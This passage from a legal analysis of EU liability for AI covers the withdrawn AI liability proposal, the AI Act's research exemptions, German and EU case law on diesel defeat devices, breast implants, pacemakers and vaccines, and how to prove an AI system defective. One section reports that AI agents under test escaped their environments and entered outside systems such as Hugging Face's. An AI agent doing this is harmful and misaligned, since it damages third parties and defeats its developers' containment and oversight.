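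Bertolini also doubts that the proposal would have fitted into national law. Courts usually judge a doctor's negligence by everything the doctor knew and could have done. For doctors using a diagnostic system, the proposal would have shifted attention to whether they had followed the system's instructions. Courts might then have treated doctors who use AI differently from those who do not, or have avoided applying the directive.

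The objection about causation is strong when a person and a machine share a task. It is much weaker for the automatic rejection, where the output is the decision and the only real question is what produced it, which the presumption would have helped to answer.

Bertolini ranks four options. The worst is to keep the proposal unchanged, which would create as much uncertainty as withdrawing it and also stand in the way of a better law. Simple withdrawal comes next, followed by a clearer fault-based rule for high-risk systems. The best, in Bertolini's view, is strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use, though the law could instead refer to the provider and the deployer. The operator could insure itself, include the cost in its prices and seek recourse against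 other companies in the supply chain.

Strict liability is attractive for the crash because the victim would be paid before anyone worked out whether the driver or the software was to blame. It suits hiring less well, because every rejection harms the applicant and many rejections are justified. A court would no longer have to decide whether anyone in the chain was careless, but it would still need a standard for deciding when a ranking had led to a wrongful rejection.

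### The dispute of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incidents gave supporters of a liability law a new argument, because the victims were not customers of either company and the harm happened during testing.

The issue came up in Parliament's debate on global AI governance on 22 October. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She compared AI companies to a phone charger manufacturer, which everyone would expect to pay if its charger exploded in someone's house.

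The comparison does not quite show that a new law is necessary, because from 9 December 2026, EU law treats AI software much like the charger if it injures someone or destroys their private property. Benifei's argument, reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), is better. He points out that fines under the AI Act may punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system acts autonomously.

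Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Síkela, speaking for the Commission, added that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

This argument is strongest on timing. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet, the new product liability rules have not been tested in court, and a law written now might duplicate them or miss the real gaps. That is a decent reason to wait before adding duties for developers, but it does not address Benifei's point about compensation.

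Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, but he proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Two exemptions in the AI Act could apply to the incidents. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption is a poor fit for a model the company intends to sell.

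Article 2(8) is more relevant. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company whose agent left a test environment by accident could reasonably argue that it never ran such a trial.

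Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the research exemption puts these incidents outside the Act. There are at least two objections. First, if the agent was running on a model already on sale in the EU, the test did not take place before release. Second, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That duty would have little effect on development if the exemption covered everything a company does before release. The second objection seems strong for a company that already sells powerful models, though the Act does not state how Article 55 and the exemption interact.

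The Commission's inquiries may provide an early answer. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin. The Commission later asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

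As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people interviewed by Bloomberg, who said that proceedings could open in December or January and that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company in breach could be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover. OpenAI may have a further defence because it disclosed its incident in July, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duties had already applied for almost a year.

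### Who would compensate the victims?

A fine would not compensate Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems an agent entered, and the 2024 Directive would do little to help them. It applies only to products that reach the EU market or enter service there, and defines entry into service as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. An unreleased agent in a Californian test environment hardly meets that definition, even if it connects to a server in Paris.

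The condition makes no difference to a company such as Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive. But if an agent under test deleted a private individual's family photographs, that person might have a strict liability claim if the agent was already on sale, but not if the developer could prove that it had never released it.

Most victims would therefore have to sue under national fault-based law. The research exemptions do not protect developers from such claims, since they only limit the scope of the AI Act. However, if Article 2(8) applies, the victim cannot point to a breach of the Act and has to show that the developer fell short of the general standard of care, for instance by containing the agent less securely than a reasonable developer would. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, and whether the victim can obtain it depends on national procedure.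 A victim that is a large company might prefer to sue in the United States, where courts usually order much broader disclosure.

Compensation may be easier to claim in some countries. French law, for example, holds people strictly liable for damage caused by things in their custody, but it is unsettled whether software counts as such a thing.

The 2022 proposal would have closed only part of this gap. It covered damage from any AI system's output, whether or not the system was on the market, and both companies and individuals could have used it. One of its recitals fits the incidents well. Under it, if someone breached a duty to limit the area in which an AI system operates and the damage occurred outside that area, a court could consider it reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output.

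But Hugging Face would still have had to prove the breach, which is the hard part. The disclosure rule would probably not have helped, because it covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent under test will often not be one. Bertolini's strict liability regime is also limited to high-risk systems. A law that covered testing, as van Sparrentak wants, would have to define its scope differently, perhaps by what a model can do, as in Altman's proposal.

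## Diesel software and breast implants: suing over a breached safety rule

The AI Act gives people harmed by a breach no claim for damages, but national law may give them one. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or carelessly breaches a law meant to protect other people must compensate them. German lawyers call such a law a *Schutzgesetz*, or protective rule. Austrian law has a similar doctrine.

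The doctrine matters most for people who have lost money but suffered no injury. German tort law generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the 2024 Directive does not cover them either. The rejected 58-year-old applicant may well need a protective rule, especially against the Canadian firm, with which she has no contract. The passenger with the wrist broken by the lift doors does not need one, because Section 823(1) already covers careless harm to life, body, health, freedom and property.

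French law has no such filter. A breach of almost any legal duty counts as fault, and the claimant then has to prove harm and causation. The debate about protective rules therefore matters mainly in Germany, Austria and countries with similar laws. No court has had to decide the question for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply yet, but courts have faced it in cases about diesel cars and breast implants.

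### Software that reacted to the weather

*The manufacturer must compensate the purchaser for damage* (Carrasco Perera, 2023) describes the case of QB, a buyer who paid €29,999 for a used Mercedes C 220 CDI in March 2014. Diesel engines can feed part of their exhaust back into the cylinders to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides. The software in QB's car cut this recirculation when the outside temperature fell below a threshold, so the car polluted more in cool weather. EU law bans such "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions, such as when one is needed to protect the engine against damage or accidents.

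QB sued Mercedes-Benz in Ravensburg, and the court there asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's vehicle approval rules protect individual buyers. QB could base a claim on ordinary negligence only if they did. The answer was not obvious, because the main purpose of the ban on defeat devices is cleaner air.

The Court's reasoning in *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21) starts from the certificate of conformity, which the manufacturer issues for each car after a national authority has approved that type of vehicle. The certificate states that the car complied with all the rules when it was built, and nobody can register the car without it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The purchaser of a vehicle equipped with an unlawful defeat device* (2023), the approval rules create a "direct link" between the manufacturer and the buyer. These rules protect the buyer's own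 interests as well as the environment, and member states must give the buyer a right to compensation if an unlawful defeat device caused a loss. Each state sets the details, but it may not make adequate compensation impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

Carrasco Perera, a Spanish professor of civil law, called this the most controversial of the Court's diesel judgments in private law. The controversy is understandable, because the judgment allows a claim about the price of a used car to rest on a rule about exhaust gases.

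### What a careless carmaker owes

Three months later, the Bundesgerichtshof (2023), Germany's highest civil court, partly changed its position. It had let buyers return their cars and recover the price only if the manufacturer had harmed them intentionally and immorally. It still refused to order such refunds for mere carelessness, which it regards as a lesser wrong. But it now accepted that the approval rules are protective rules and that a careless manufacturer owes the buyer the "difference damage", the amount by which the buyer overpaid. The trial court sets this at 5% to 15% of the purchase price.

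In a later case, a buyer known as DS paid €32,000 for a used Volkswagen, so his compensation would be between €1,600 and €4,800. If the court chose 10% of the price, or €3,200, that would mean the car was really worth €28,800 when he bought it. The court would then add the value of his use of the car to the car's remaining value, and deduct any amount above €28,800 from his compensation. The table uses invented figures for use and remaining value.

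| Value of use so far | Remaining value | Total | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9,000 | €17,000 | €26,000 | €3,200 |
| €18,000 | €12,500 | €30,500 | €1,500 |
| €24,000 | €9,000 | €33,000 | €0 |

A buyer who drives a lot during a long case can therefore end up with nothing. This gives the manufacturer a reason to delay and is hard to reconcile with a right to adequate compensation.

The Ravensburg court had similar doubts and sent further questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), Case C-666/23, the Court accepted both the deduction and the 15% ceiling in principle, but the German court must still check that they leave the buyers with adequate compensation. The Bundesgerichtshof (2026) was still applying its 2023 rule in April 2026.

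### Official approval and later updates

DS's car originally contained software that recognised when the car was on a test bench. In October 2015 the German vehicle authority ordered Volkswagen to remove it. The authority approved the replacement software, which was installed in DS's car in March 2017, but the update introduced another defeat device, this one dependent on temperature. The update was important to his case because his claim over the original software had expired by the time the case reached the court in Luxembourg.

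Volkswagen argued that it had made an unavoidable mistake about the law. Under German case law, a manufacturer could escape liability on this ground if the authority had approved the device, or would have approved it if asked. The Court of Justice rejected both versions of the defence. An authority may approve a vehicle type without knowing about the device, and if approval were an excuse, buyers would lose their claims whenever their car matched the approved type. It also makes no difference whether the manufacturer installed the device in the factory or later, according to the Court's press release, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025).

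If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a certificate from an outside body would not protect the maker of a diagnostic system that breaches the AI Act. The Canadian firm would have an even weaker defence, because it assesses its recruitment software itself. Courts would treat an update that made compliant software non-compliant the same as a fault present from the start. However, the Court rejected Volkswagen's defence because it would have undermined a right to compensation that EU law already required. The AI Act contains no such right, so a national court could be more forgiving about legal mistakes, and the Act's vaguer terms would make it easier for companies to plead them.

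Volkswagen expected the ruling to have little effect because few diesel cases were still pending in Germany (Claims Journal (2025)). Litigation continues in Austria, where it has exposed two practical problems that AI claimants could also face.

A defendant can pay to avoid a precedent. Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2026), had referred questions to the EU Court of Justice in at least four cases against Volkswagen. Volkswagen conceded the claims in all four, and the court withdrew its questions between November 2025 and January 2026. An AI provider facing the first claim over a breach of the Act could do the same, at little cost if the claim is small.

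The other concerns legal costs. Suppose DS asks for 15%, or €4,800, and the court awards 5%, or €1,600, a third of his claim. If the costs are €6,000 and the court divides them according to success, he pays €4,000 and ends up €2,400 worse off than if he had not sued. An Austrian court has asked the Court of Justice whether cost rules may work this way when nobody can predict how much within the range a judge will award (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-43/26, Volkswagen* (2026)). Compensation for an unfair ranking would be at least as hard to predict.

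### Engine makers and model suppliers

Carmakers often install engines from another company, sometimes one in the same group. If the engine contains the unlawful software, the car's buyer may want to sue the engine maker as well as the carmaker.

German courts have mostly rejected such claims for carelessness. The Munich Higher Regional Court, OLG München (2023), held that only the carmaker has a duty to issue a correct certificate of conformity, so an engine maker cannot breach it. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH, Beschluss vom 31.07.2023* (2023), a claim against an engine maker failed because the buyer had not shown that the carmaker intentionally broke the law, a breach in which the engine maker could have taken part. The court repeated this in *BGH, Beschluss vom 10.12.2024* (2024).

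This leaves an odd gap when an engine maker hides the software from a carmaker that is merely careless. The carmaker has committed no intentional breach, so the engine maker cannot be liable for participating in one. The buyer would have to show that the engine maker itself caused harm intentionally and immorally. The Munich court pointed out that this requires especially reprehensible conduct.

Austrian courts have also asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law requires a different result when the engine maker and the carmaker belong to the same group. Those questions (Case C-9/26 and others) were pending in April 2026, when the Oberster Gerichtshof (2026) decided a case about a used Audi. The defendant was the parent company, which had commissioned the engine's development but had not developed or built the engine itself. The buyer alleged that the parent knew everything and had approved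 the strategic decisions. The court found this too vague to make the parent liable as a co-producer and ruled without waiting for the EU court's answer.

The supplier of a language model is in much the same position as the engine maker. Suppose the Canadian firm builds its recruitment software on another company's model, and the model company knows that the model handles career breaks badly. The firm is the provider, so it bears the duties on risk management and accuracy for high-risk systems. Under the German reasoning, a rejected applicant could sue the model company for a breach of those duties only if the firm had breached them intentionally and the model company had taken part.

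She could try to rely on the model company's own duties under the Act, such as its duty to give information to companies that build on its model. But these duties mainly help those companies comply, and a court would have to read them generously to find that they also protect job applicants. The 2024 Directive is much stricter on suppliers because it makes the maker of a defective component directly liable, though only for the kinds of damage the Directive covers. If the Court of Justice decides in C-9/26 that an engine maker can be liable alongside the carmaker, claimants will have a better argument against model suppliers, at least those in the same group as the provider.

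### The certifier of the breast implants

In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). French authorities established in 2010 that PIP had used industrial silicone, and Schmitt had the implants removed. By then PIP was insolvent. She sued TÜV Rheinland, the certification company that had audited PIP's quality system, for €40,000, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017).

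TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, an organisation that checks products under EU safety law before they can go on sale. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

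The Court accepted that the certifier's involvement is meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a certifier must compensate them. Brick Court Chambers, whose barrister David Anderson represented TÜV Rheinland, notes that national law may not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones (equivalence) or make them practically impossible to win (effectiveness).

In the national courts, patients' prospects then differed considerably by country, although the implants and the certifier were the same. Schmitt lost in the Bundesgerichtshof in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. In February 2020, in a claim by a health insurer that had paid for other women's operations, the same court held that the certifier's duties can be protective rules, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether TÜV Rheinland had breached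 them. In France, the Cour de cassation in 2018 set aside a judgment that had cleared the company, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent.

In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen trace the consequences of *Schmitt* beyond medical devices to private standards and certification across EU law, both of which the AI Act relies on. Notified bodies will assess AI in some lifts and medical devices, and Article 31 requires them to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes their liability. The legislature evidently expected that someone might sue them, though the Act does not specify on what grounds.

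### Does the AI Act protect individuals in this sense?

In the diesel cases, EU law required member states to provide a claim, whereas in *Schmitt* it only permitted them to. A claimant relying on the AI Act would prefer the diesel reasoning because it would bind courts in every member state. But that reasoning depended heavily on the certificate each car buyer receives. The provider of a high-risk AI system also draws up a declaration of conformity, which a job applicant assessed by the system never sees.

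The customer's position may be closer to the car buyer's. If the supermarket chain pays €100,000 for recruitment software and later learns that an authority may ban it, it has overpaid, much as DS did. On the German scale, it could claim between €5,000 and €15,000. It would be strange if the Act protected the chain's investment but gave nothing to the applicants it rejected, whose rights the high-risk rules on recruitment are meant to protect.

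If the Court of Justice followed *Schmitt* instead, German courts would apply their own test. The Bundesgerichtshof set it out in its 2023 diesel judgment:

- The legislature must have wanted the rule to protect individuals, at least as a secondary aim. An incidental benefit to them is not enough.
- A claim for damages must make sense within liability law as a whole.
- The harm must be the kind that the rule is meant to prevent.
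- The claimant must be one of the people whom the rule is meant to protect.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to consider whether its system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. These interests belong to individuals, so the legislature almost certainly wanted to protect people such as the applicant. It is less clear which kinds of harm Article 9 covers. Age discrimination is a risk to a fundamental right, but if someone loses an interview because the software misreads the date on a foreign diploma, a court might treat this as an ordinary financial loss that Article 9 is not meant to prevent.

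Article 9 also mainly regulates a process, and Teichmann's point about residual harm suggests that a court should hesitate to allow a claim for every shortcoming in it. The applicant would have to show that a proper analysis would have led to different software or instructions, and that this would have changed her ranking. She has a decent case if the Canadian firm never tested shortened job histories, but the firm has not breached Article 9 if it tested them and reasonably accepted a small difference between age groups.

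The deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers under Article 26(2) looks more like a protective rule, because human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The deployer also deals directly with the people affected. The chain has to tell applicants that it uses the software and, in many cases, explain the decision. That relationship is closer to the "direct link" in the diesel cases than any between the applicant and the Canadian firm.

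The duty is also fairly concrete. A court can establish whether the chain trained its recruiters and how many rankings each had to approve in a morning. If the court accepts Laux and Ruschemeier's view that deployers must make overseers aware of automation bias, it can also check whether the chain did so.

Causation would still defeat many of these claims. The six-point fall in the chain's shortlisting rate meant 240 lost interviews among its 4,000 older applicants. If one interview in ten leads to a job, 24 people missed out, but nobody can tell which 24. German courts normally require proof that the particular applicant would have been hired. French courts can compensate the loss of a chance, so the same evidence could help every applicant in France but not most of those in Germany.

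The duties to register in the EU database and to report serious incidents are less promising grounds for a claim, because they mainly serve the authorities. An applicant would struggle to show that the legislature also intended them to support her claim for compensation. The case would be stronger if a known fault injured more people because it was reported late.

### The arguments about what the legislature wanted

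The best argument against treating any of these duties as protective rules is that the legislature did not include a right to damages in the AI Act, although it had expressly created one in Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The AI Act gives people only a right to complain and a right to an explanation. The legislature also considered a separate law on liability for AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. If every breach of the Act supported a claim for financial loss, the Act would also create a large exception to the German rule that people are not normally liable for such loss when they cause it through carelessness.

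These points seem stronger against an EU-wide right to damages than against protective status in national law. Section 823(2) exists for laws that are silent on compensation. The Act's preamble preserves existing compensation rights, which in Germany include claims for breach of a protective rule. The withdrawn proposal does not help companies much either. It would only have changed the rules on evidence, so its withdrawal left existing national claims unchanged.

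Article 110 of the Act also supports claimants. It adds the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which they can seek compensation for a group. That would make little sense if a breach could never support a claim for damages. But a representative action is only a procedure, so the group's right to compensation must come from elsewhere. These actions also cover only consumers, so they can help people refused a loan by a bank's software but not job applicants.

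German courts will probably treat the duties on oversight, accuracy and risk management as protective rules where the harm is an injury or discrimination. They are less likely to do so for other financial losses, where claimants would benefit most from it. The Court of Justice could rule as it did in the diesel cases, but *Schmitt* fits the Act better, because it also concerned people whom a safety law protects without giving them any document to rely on.

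### Claiming for fault and for a defect together

A person injured by an AI system may want to sue both under the 2024 Directive and for breach of a duty. *LF v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-338/24), decided on 26 March 2026, confirms that the 1985 Directive allowed a claim for breach of a duty alongside a claim under the Directive itself.

*EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) describes the case of LF, who received the vaccine Revaxis in France on 20 March 2003 and later fell ill. In 2016 an expert found that her condition had stabilised and that nobody could conclude that the vaccine had caused it. LF sued Sanofi Pasteur for fault and for a defective product. The lower courts held that she had sued too late, but the Cour de cassation disagreed in 2023, holding that the time limit for suing starts to run only when a progressive illness stabilises. The case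 went to the Court of Appeal in Rouen, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

The difficulty was the ten-year limit in the 1985 Directive, which runs from the product's release. The vaccine must have been on the market by March 2003, so the ten years had ended by March 2013, more than three years before the expert found LF's condition stable. Advocate General Laila Medina considered the limit invalid for injured people in this position, according to EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog. The Court did not follow her. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* concludes that the ten-year limit still applies to progressive illnesses under the old law.

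The Court confirmed that fault-based claims under national law can exist alongside strict liability, as William Fry's *Sanofi Pasteur SA* explains. Dilworth found the judgment unsurprising, but the point is useful to someone whose strict liability claim has expired, because national law sets the time limit for a fault-based claim.

On Medina's reading, the fault has to be something more than the defect itself. She gave the example of failures in vigilance, meaning failures to watch for harm after release. The 2024 Directive draws a similar boundary by preserving national claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. A patient who argues only that a diagnostic system was too inaccurate to sell is alleging a defect, and a court might hold her to the Directive's rules. If she can show that the provider received reports of missed tumours for five months and did nothing, she has a separate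 fault to rely on, one that falls quite precisely within the provider's duties under the AI Act to monitor and correct its system.

The boundary does not matter for claims outside the Directive, such as the rejected applicant's claim or a patient's claim that a hospital failed to train its staff to use the system.

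## Pacemakers and vaccines: proving a defect

A claimant has to prove an alleged defect, but the 1985 Directive did not specify what evidence was enough. The Court of Justice considered this question in a case about suspect pacemakers that nobody had tested, and in another about a vaccine, where there was no scientific consensus that it could cause the patient's illness. Courts will probably turn to both cases when deciding whether a wrong output shows that an AI system is defective.

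### Pacemakers that nobody tested

Two patients in Germany received Guidant pacemakers, one in September 1999 and the other in April 2000. On 22 July 2005 the importer warned doctors that a sealing component might gradually decay. The battery could then run down early, and the pacemaker could stop stimulating the heart without warning. No test could predict which devices would fail. The importer advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers of patients who depended on them. Both patients had theirs replaced that autumn. Nobody had tested the old devices, which no longer exist.

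The failure figures come from the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015). Of 78,000 devices sold, about 28,000 were still in patients. The manufacturer predicted that between 0.17% and 0.51% of these, or about 48 to 143 devices, would fail during their remaining life. In January 2006 it raised the range to between 0.31% and 0.88%. An expert put the risk at 17 to 20 times the usual level for pacemakers. Even so, more than 99% of the suspect devices would probably have kept working, perhaps including the two in this case.

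The patients' health insurer sued Boston Scientific, which had taken over the importer, for €2,655 and €5,914. Boston Scientific replied that nobody had found a fault in either device. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, it also argued that the devices should be judged by the expectations of a medical specialist, who knows that no implant is completely safe. The Bundesgerichtshof was inclined to use the patient's expectations instead, and thought a patient could expect a failure rate close to zero.

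In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH przeciwko AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (March 2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union assessed safety by the product's purpose and properties and by the needs of the people who use it. Pacemaker patients are entitled to an especially high level of safety because they are particularly vulnerable and a failure can do them exceptional harm. Once a potential defect has been established in a group or production series of such devices, a court may therefore treat every device in it as defective.

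The Court also held that the replacement operation counts as damage from personal injury if the patient needs it to remove the defect. This condition mattered in a companion case about an implanted defibrillator, whose magnetic switch could stick and prevent a life-saving shock. Doctors could deactivate the switch, as the importer had recommended, so the German court had to check whether surgery was necessary. The same question will often arise with software. If a provider can correct an insulin pump's dosing program with an update, a patient will struggle to show that an operation to remove the pump is necessary.

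### How far the batch argument goes

Lawyers disagreed about which other products the judgment covered. *Defective Products* (West, 2015) limits it to products with unusual functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. The law firm Michelmores notes that some commentators would extend it to vehicles, safety equipment and children's products. An appeal court in Berlin applied it to an artificial hip, according to Simmons & Simmons' *German court decides on liability for suspected faultiness of hip endoprotheses* (2016). The recitals of the 2024 Directive keep the rule and give life-sustaining medical devices as their example, which favours a fairly narrow reading.

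AI software fits the batch argument better than pacemakers do. Each pacemaker had its own seal, which might or might not decay, but every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), so a flaw in one copy is present in all of them. If version 4.2 of a diagnostic system analysed a patient's scan, she could rely on tests of that version at any other hospital. The provider could object if her hospital had retrained its copy or changed the threshold for raising an alarm.

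But a shared flaw may not be enough for someone who has already suffered harm. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung* (2023), a woman's artificial hip, implanted in 2007, had a 36-millimetre ceramic lining that later broke. Linings of this size broke in 0.82% of cases, compared with 0.2% for linings of the same material in all sizes. She relied on the pacemaker judgment and lost. Surgeons had replaced her hip because it had broken, not as a precaution, so the suspicion of a defect had not caused her injury. She had to prove that an actual defect had caused the break.

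The batch argument therefore mainly helps people recover the cost of precautions. If a provider warned that its diagnostic system had been missing tumours, a patient with a negative result might be able to claim the cost of a second biopsy. But a patient whose missed tumour had already spread would have to show that the flaw affected her own scan.

A patient would face another obstacle in Germany, where courts distinguish manufacturing defects, which affect individual items, from design defects, which affect the whole product line. Because copies of an AI model are identical, nearly every flaw in one would be a design defect. In the hip case, the Bundesgerichtshof asked whether a safer design had been ready for mass production when the hip was sold. A patient would find that hard to prove about an AI system. The European Law Institute reads the 2024 Directive as not requiring such proof,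 but German courts may be slow to give up a familiar test.

### A vaccine and an unexplained illness

*W v Sanofi Pasteur* concerned a man, J.W., who was vaccinated against hepatitis B between late 1998 and mid-1999. His symptoms began in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer in 2006, and he died in 2011. The claimants pointed to his previous good health, his lack of a family history of the disease and the short time between the vaccination and the first symptoms. The Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. Numerous studies have found no link (Medical Xpress, 2017).

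In its *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in answer to the French courts, that a court may find a defect and a causal link from "serious, specific and consistent evidence", even without scientific proof. If only medical research counted, claimants could never win where research neither confirms nor rules out a link. A defect must still be the most plausible explanation once the court has also considered the manufacturer's evidence.

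The burden of proof stays with the claimant. National legislatures and courts may not draw up a list of facts that automatically proves the causal link. A member state therefore could not have enacted a rule that three similar errors in a month prove an AI system caused an injury. The presumptions in the 2024 Directive are different because the EU legislature created them and defendants can rebut them. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* nonetheless traces them to the same French case law on circumstantial evidence.

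Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska (2021), in *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*, approve of the judgment, but Cooper, in *C-621/15*, argues that it distorts scientific knowledge and could encourage distrust of vaccines.

The critics have a good point about coincidence. Suppose doctors vaccinate a million adults, and five in every 100,000 adults develop multiple sclerosis each year for other reasons. About four of those vaccinated would then fall ill within a month by chance. All four could have been healthy before, with no family history of the disease. The number of reported cases means little until someone compares it with the number expected without the vaccine. AI claimants face the same problem, but an expert can often measure how often an AI system fails by testing it.

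### When a wrong output shows a defect

Suppose a bicycle fork factory uses an AI camera system to find cracked forks. The provider declares that the system misses 0.5% of them. A cracked fork gets through and snaps, and the cyclist breaks her collarbone. She has an easy claim against the fork maker. But if that company is insolvent, she may want to sue the system's provider, and she must then prove that the system was defective too.

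If the factory produces 10,000 cracked forks a year, a system that performs as declared lets 50 through, while one that misses 3% lets 300 through. Somebody will end up with a cracked fork in either case, so the cyclist can tell almost nothing about how good the system is from her accident alone and needs the miss rate.

An expert could measure the miss rate by running the system on 2,000 forks known to be cracked. It would miss about 10 at the declared rate and about 60 at a rate of 3%, a difference that chance could hardly explain. A test on 100 forks would be much less useful, because even a system that meets its declared rate would miss at least one of them about 39% of the time.

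If the system does miss 0.5%, her claim will usually fail, because the law does not require products to be absolutely safe. In the hip case, the Bundesgerichtshof reasoned that patients were not entitled to expect that a lining would never break, because both sides accepted that in 2007 nobody could entirely rule out breaks in joints with two ceramic surfaces.

She might still win if the system has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. Suppose 2% of the cracked forks are black, and the system misses 20% of those but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still about 0.5%. The choice of comparison group also mattered in the hip case, where the appeal court compared 36-millimetre linings only with others of that size.

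If the system misses 3%, her claim is much stronger, because that is six times the declared rate. But no fixed multiple makes a product defective. The pacemakers' risk was 17 to 20 times the usual level, while the hip linings broke about four times as often as the average for all sizes. The consequences of a failure also matter, and a missed crack in a fork is more dangerous than one in a bicycle bell.

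### Declared accuracy, a careful human or the best system

A court needs a standard to compare the miss rate with. Suppose a careful human inspector misses 2% of cracked forks and the best rival system misses 0.2%. The table shows how the choice of standard could change the outcome.

| Actual miss rate | Cracked forks missed per 10,000 | Against declared accuracy (0.5%) | Against a careful inspector (2%) | Against the best rival (0.2%) |
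|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | Meets it | Better | Worse |
| 1% | 100 | Worse | Better | Worse |
| 3% | 300 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The cyclist would rely on declared accuracy if the system missed 1% or 3%, and the provider would rely on it if the system missed 0.5%. Declared accuracy is a reasonable starting point, because courts must consider how the manufacturer presents a product, and the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy. A system that falls short of its declared accuracy is probably defective. But a system that meets it may still be unsafe, because the provider chooses the figure. If the provider declared a miss rate of 5%, a system could meet that figure and still perform worse than any competent inspector. The provider may also have measured the rate on clean, well-lit images that look nothing like those from the factory.

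A provider whose system misses 1% would prefer to be compared with a careful human, since the factory now sells half as many cracked forks as it would with human inspectors. This is a serious argument, because liability that drove the system off the market would leave cyclists worse off. But people and machines make different mistakes. The system might find hairline cracks that no inspector could see, yet miss a wide one because of a reflection. Its good average doesn't help a cyclist hurt by that wide crack. The human standard also becomes too lenient once machines are clearly better. If every other system on the market missed less than 0.5%, one that missed 1.9% would still pass.

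Someone injured despite a miss rate of 0.5% would have to argue that the best available system sets the standard. The German test of whether a safer design was ready for production gives her some support. But if it did set the standard, every other provider would be selling a defective product, and the 2024 Directive expressly states that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The best rival might also achieve its low miss rate by rejecting thousands of sound forks. A court has to look at false alarms too, because a system that rejected every fork would miss no cracks.

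A comparison with similar systems sold at the time seems fairer than any of these. The expert in the pacemaker case made such a comparison, and the German courts looked for one in the hip case but found too little data on other makers' linings. AI providers rarely publish comparable error rates either. The comparison would also excuse every provider if the whole industry performed badly, and in that case the performance of a careful human is a useful minimum. The European Law Institute expects the threshold to be particularly hard to set because the technology is improving so fast.

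An error rate may be the wrong measure for some outputs. The Institute asks whether the public may expect a chatbot never to encourage suicide. If a court decides that the public may expect this, a single answer encouraging suicide could prove a defect, however many harmless answers the chatbot has given. The provider would correctly reply that nobody can rule out every harmful answer from a language model, but that may only show that the provider needs further safeguards, such as a separate filter.

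### Linking the flaw to the injury

Even if a court finds that the system with a 3% miss rate is defective, the cyclist must still show that the defect caused her accident, because a sound system would also have missed some forks. A system with the declared miss rate would have let through 50 cracked forks instead of 300, so the chance that it would have caught hers is at least 250 in 300, or 83%. If the defective system had missed only 1%, the chance would be at least 50%.

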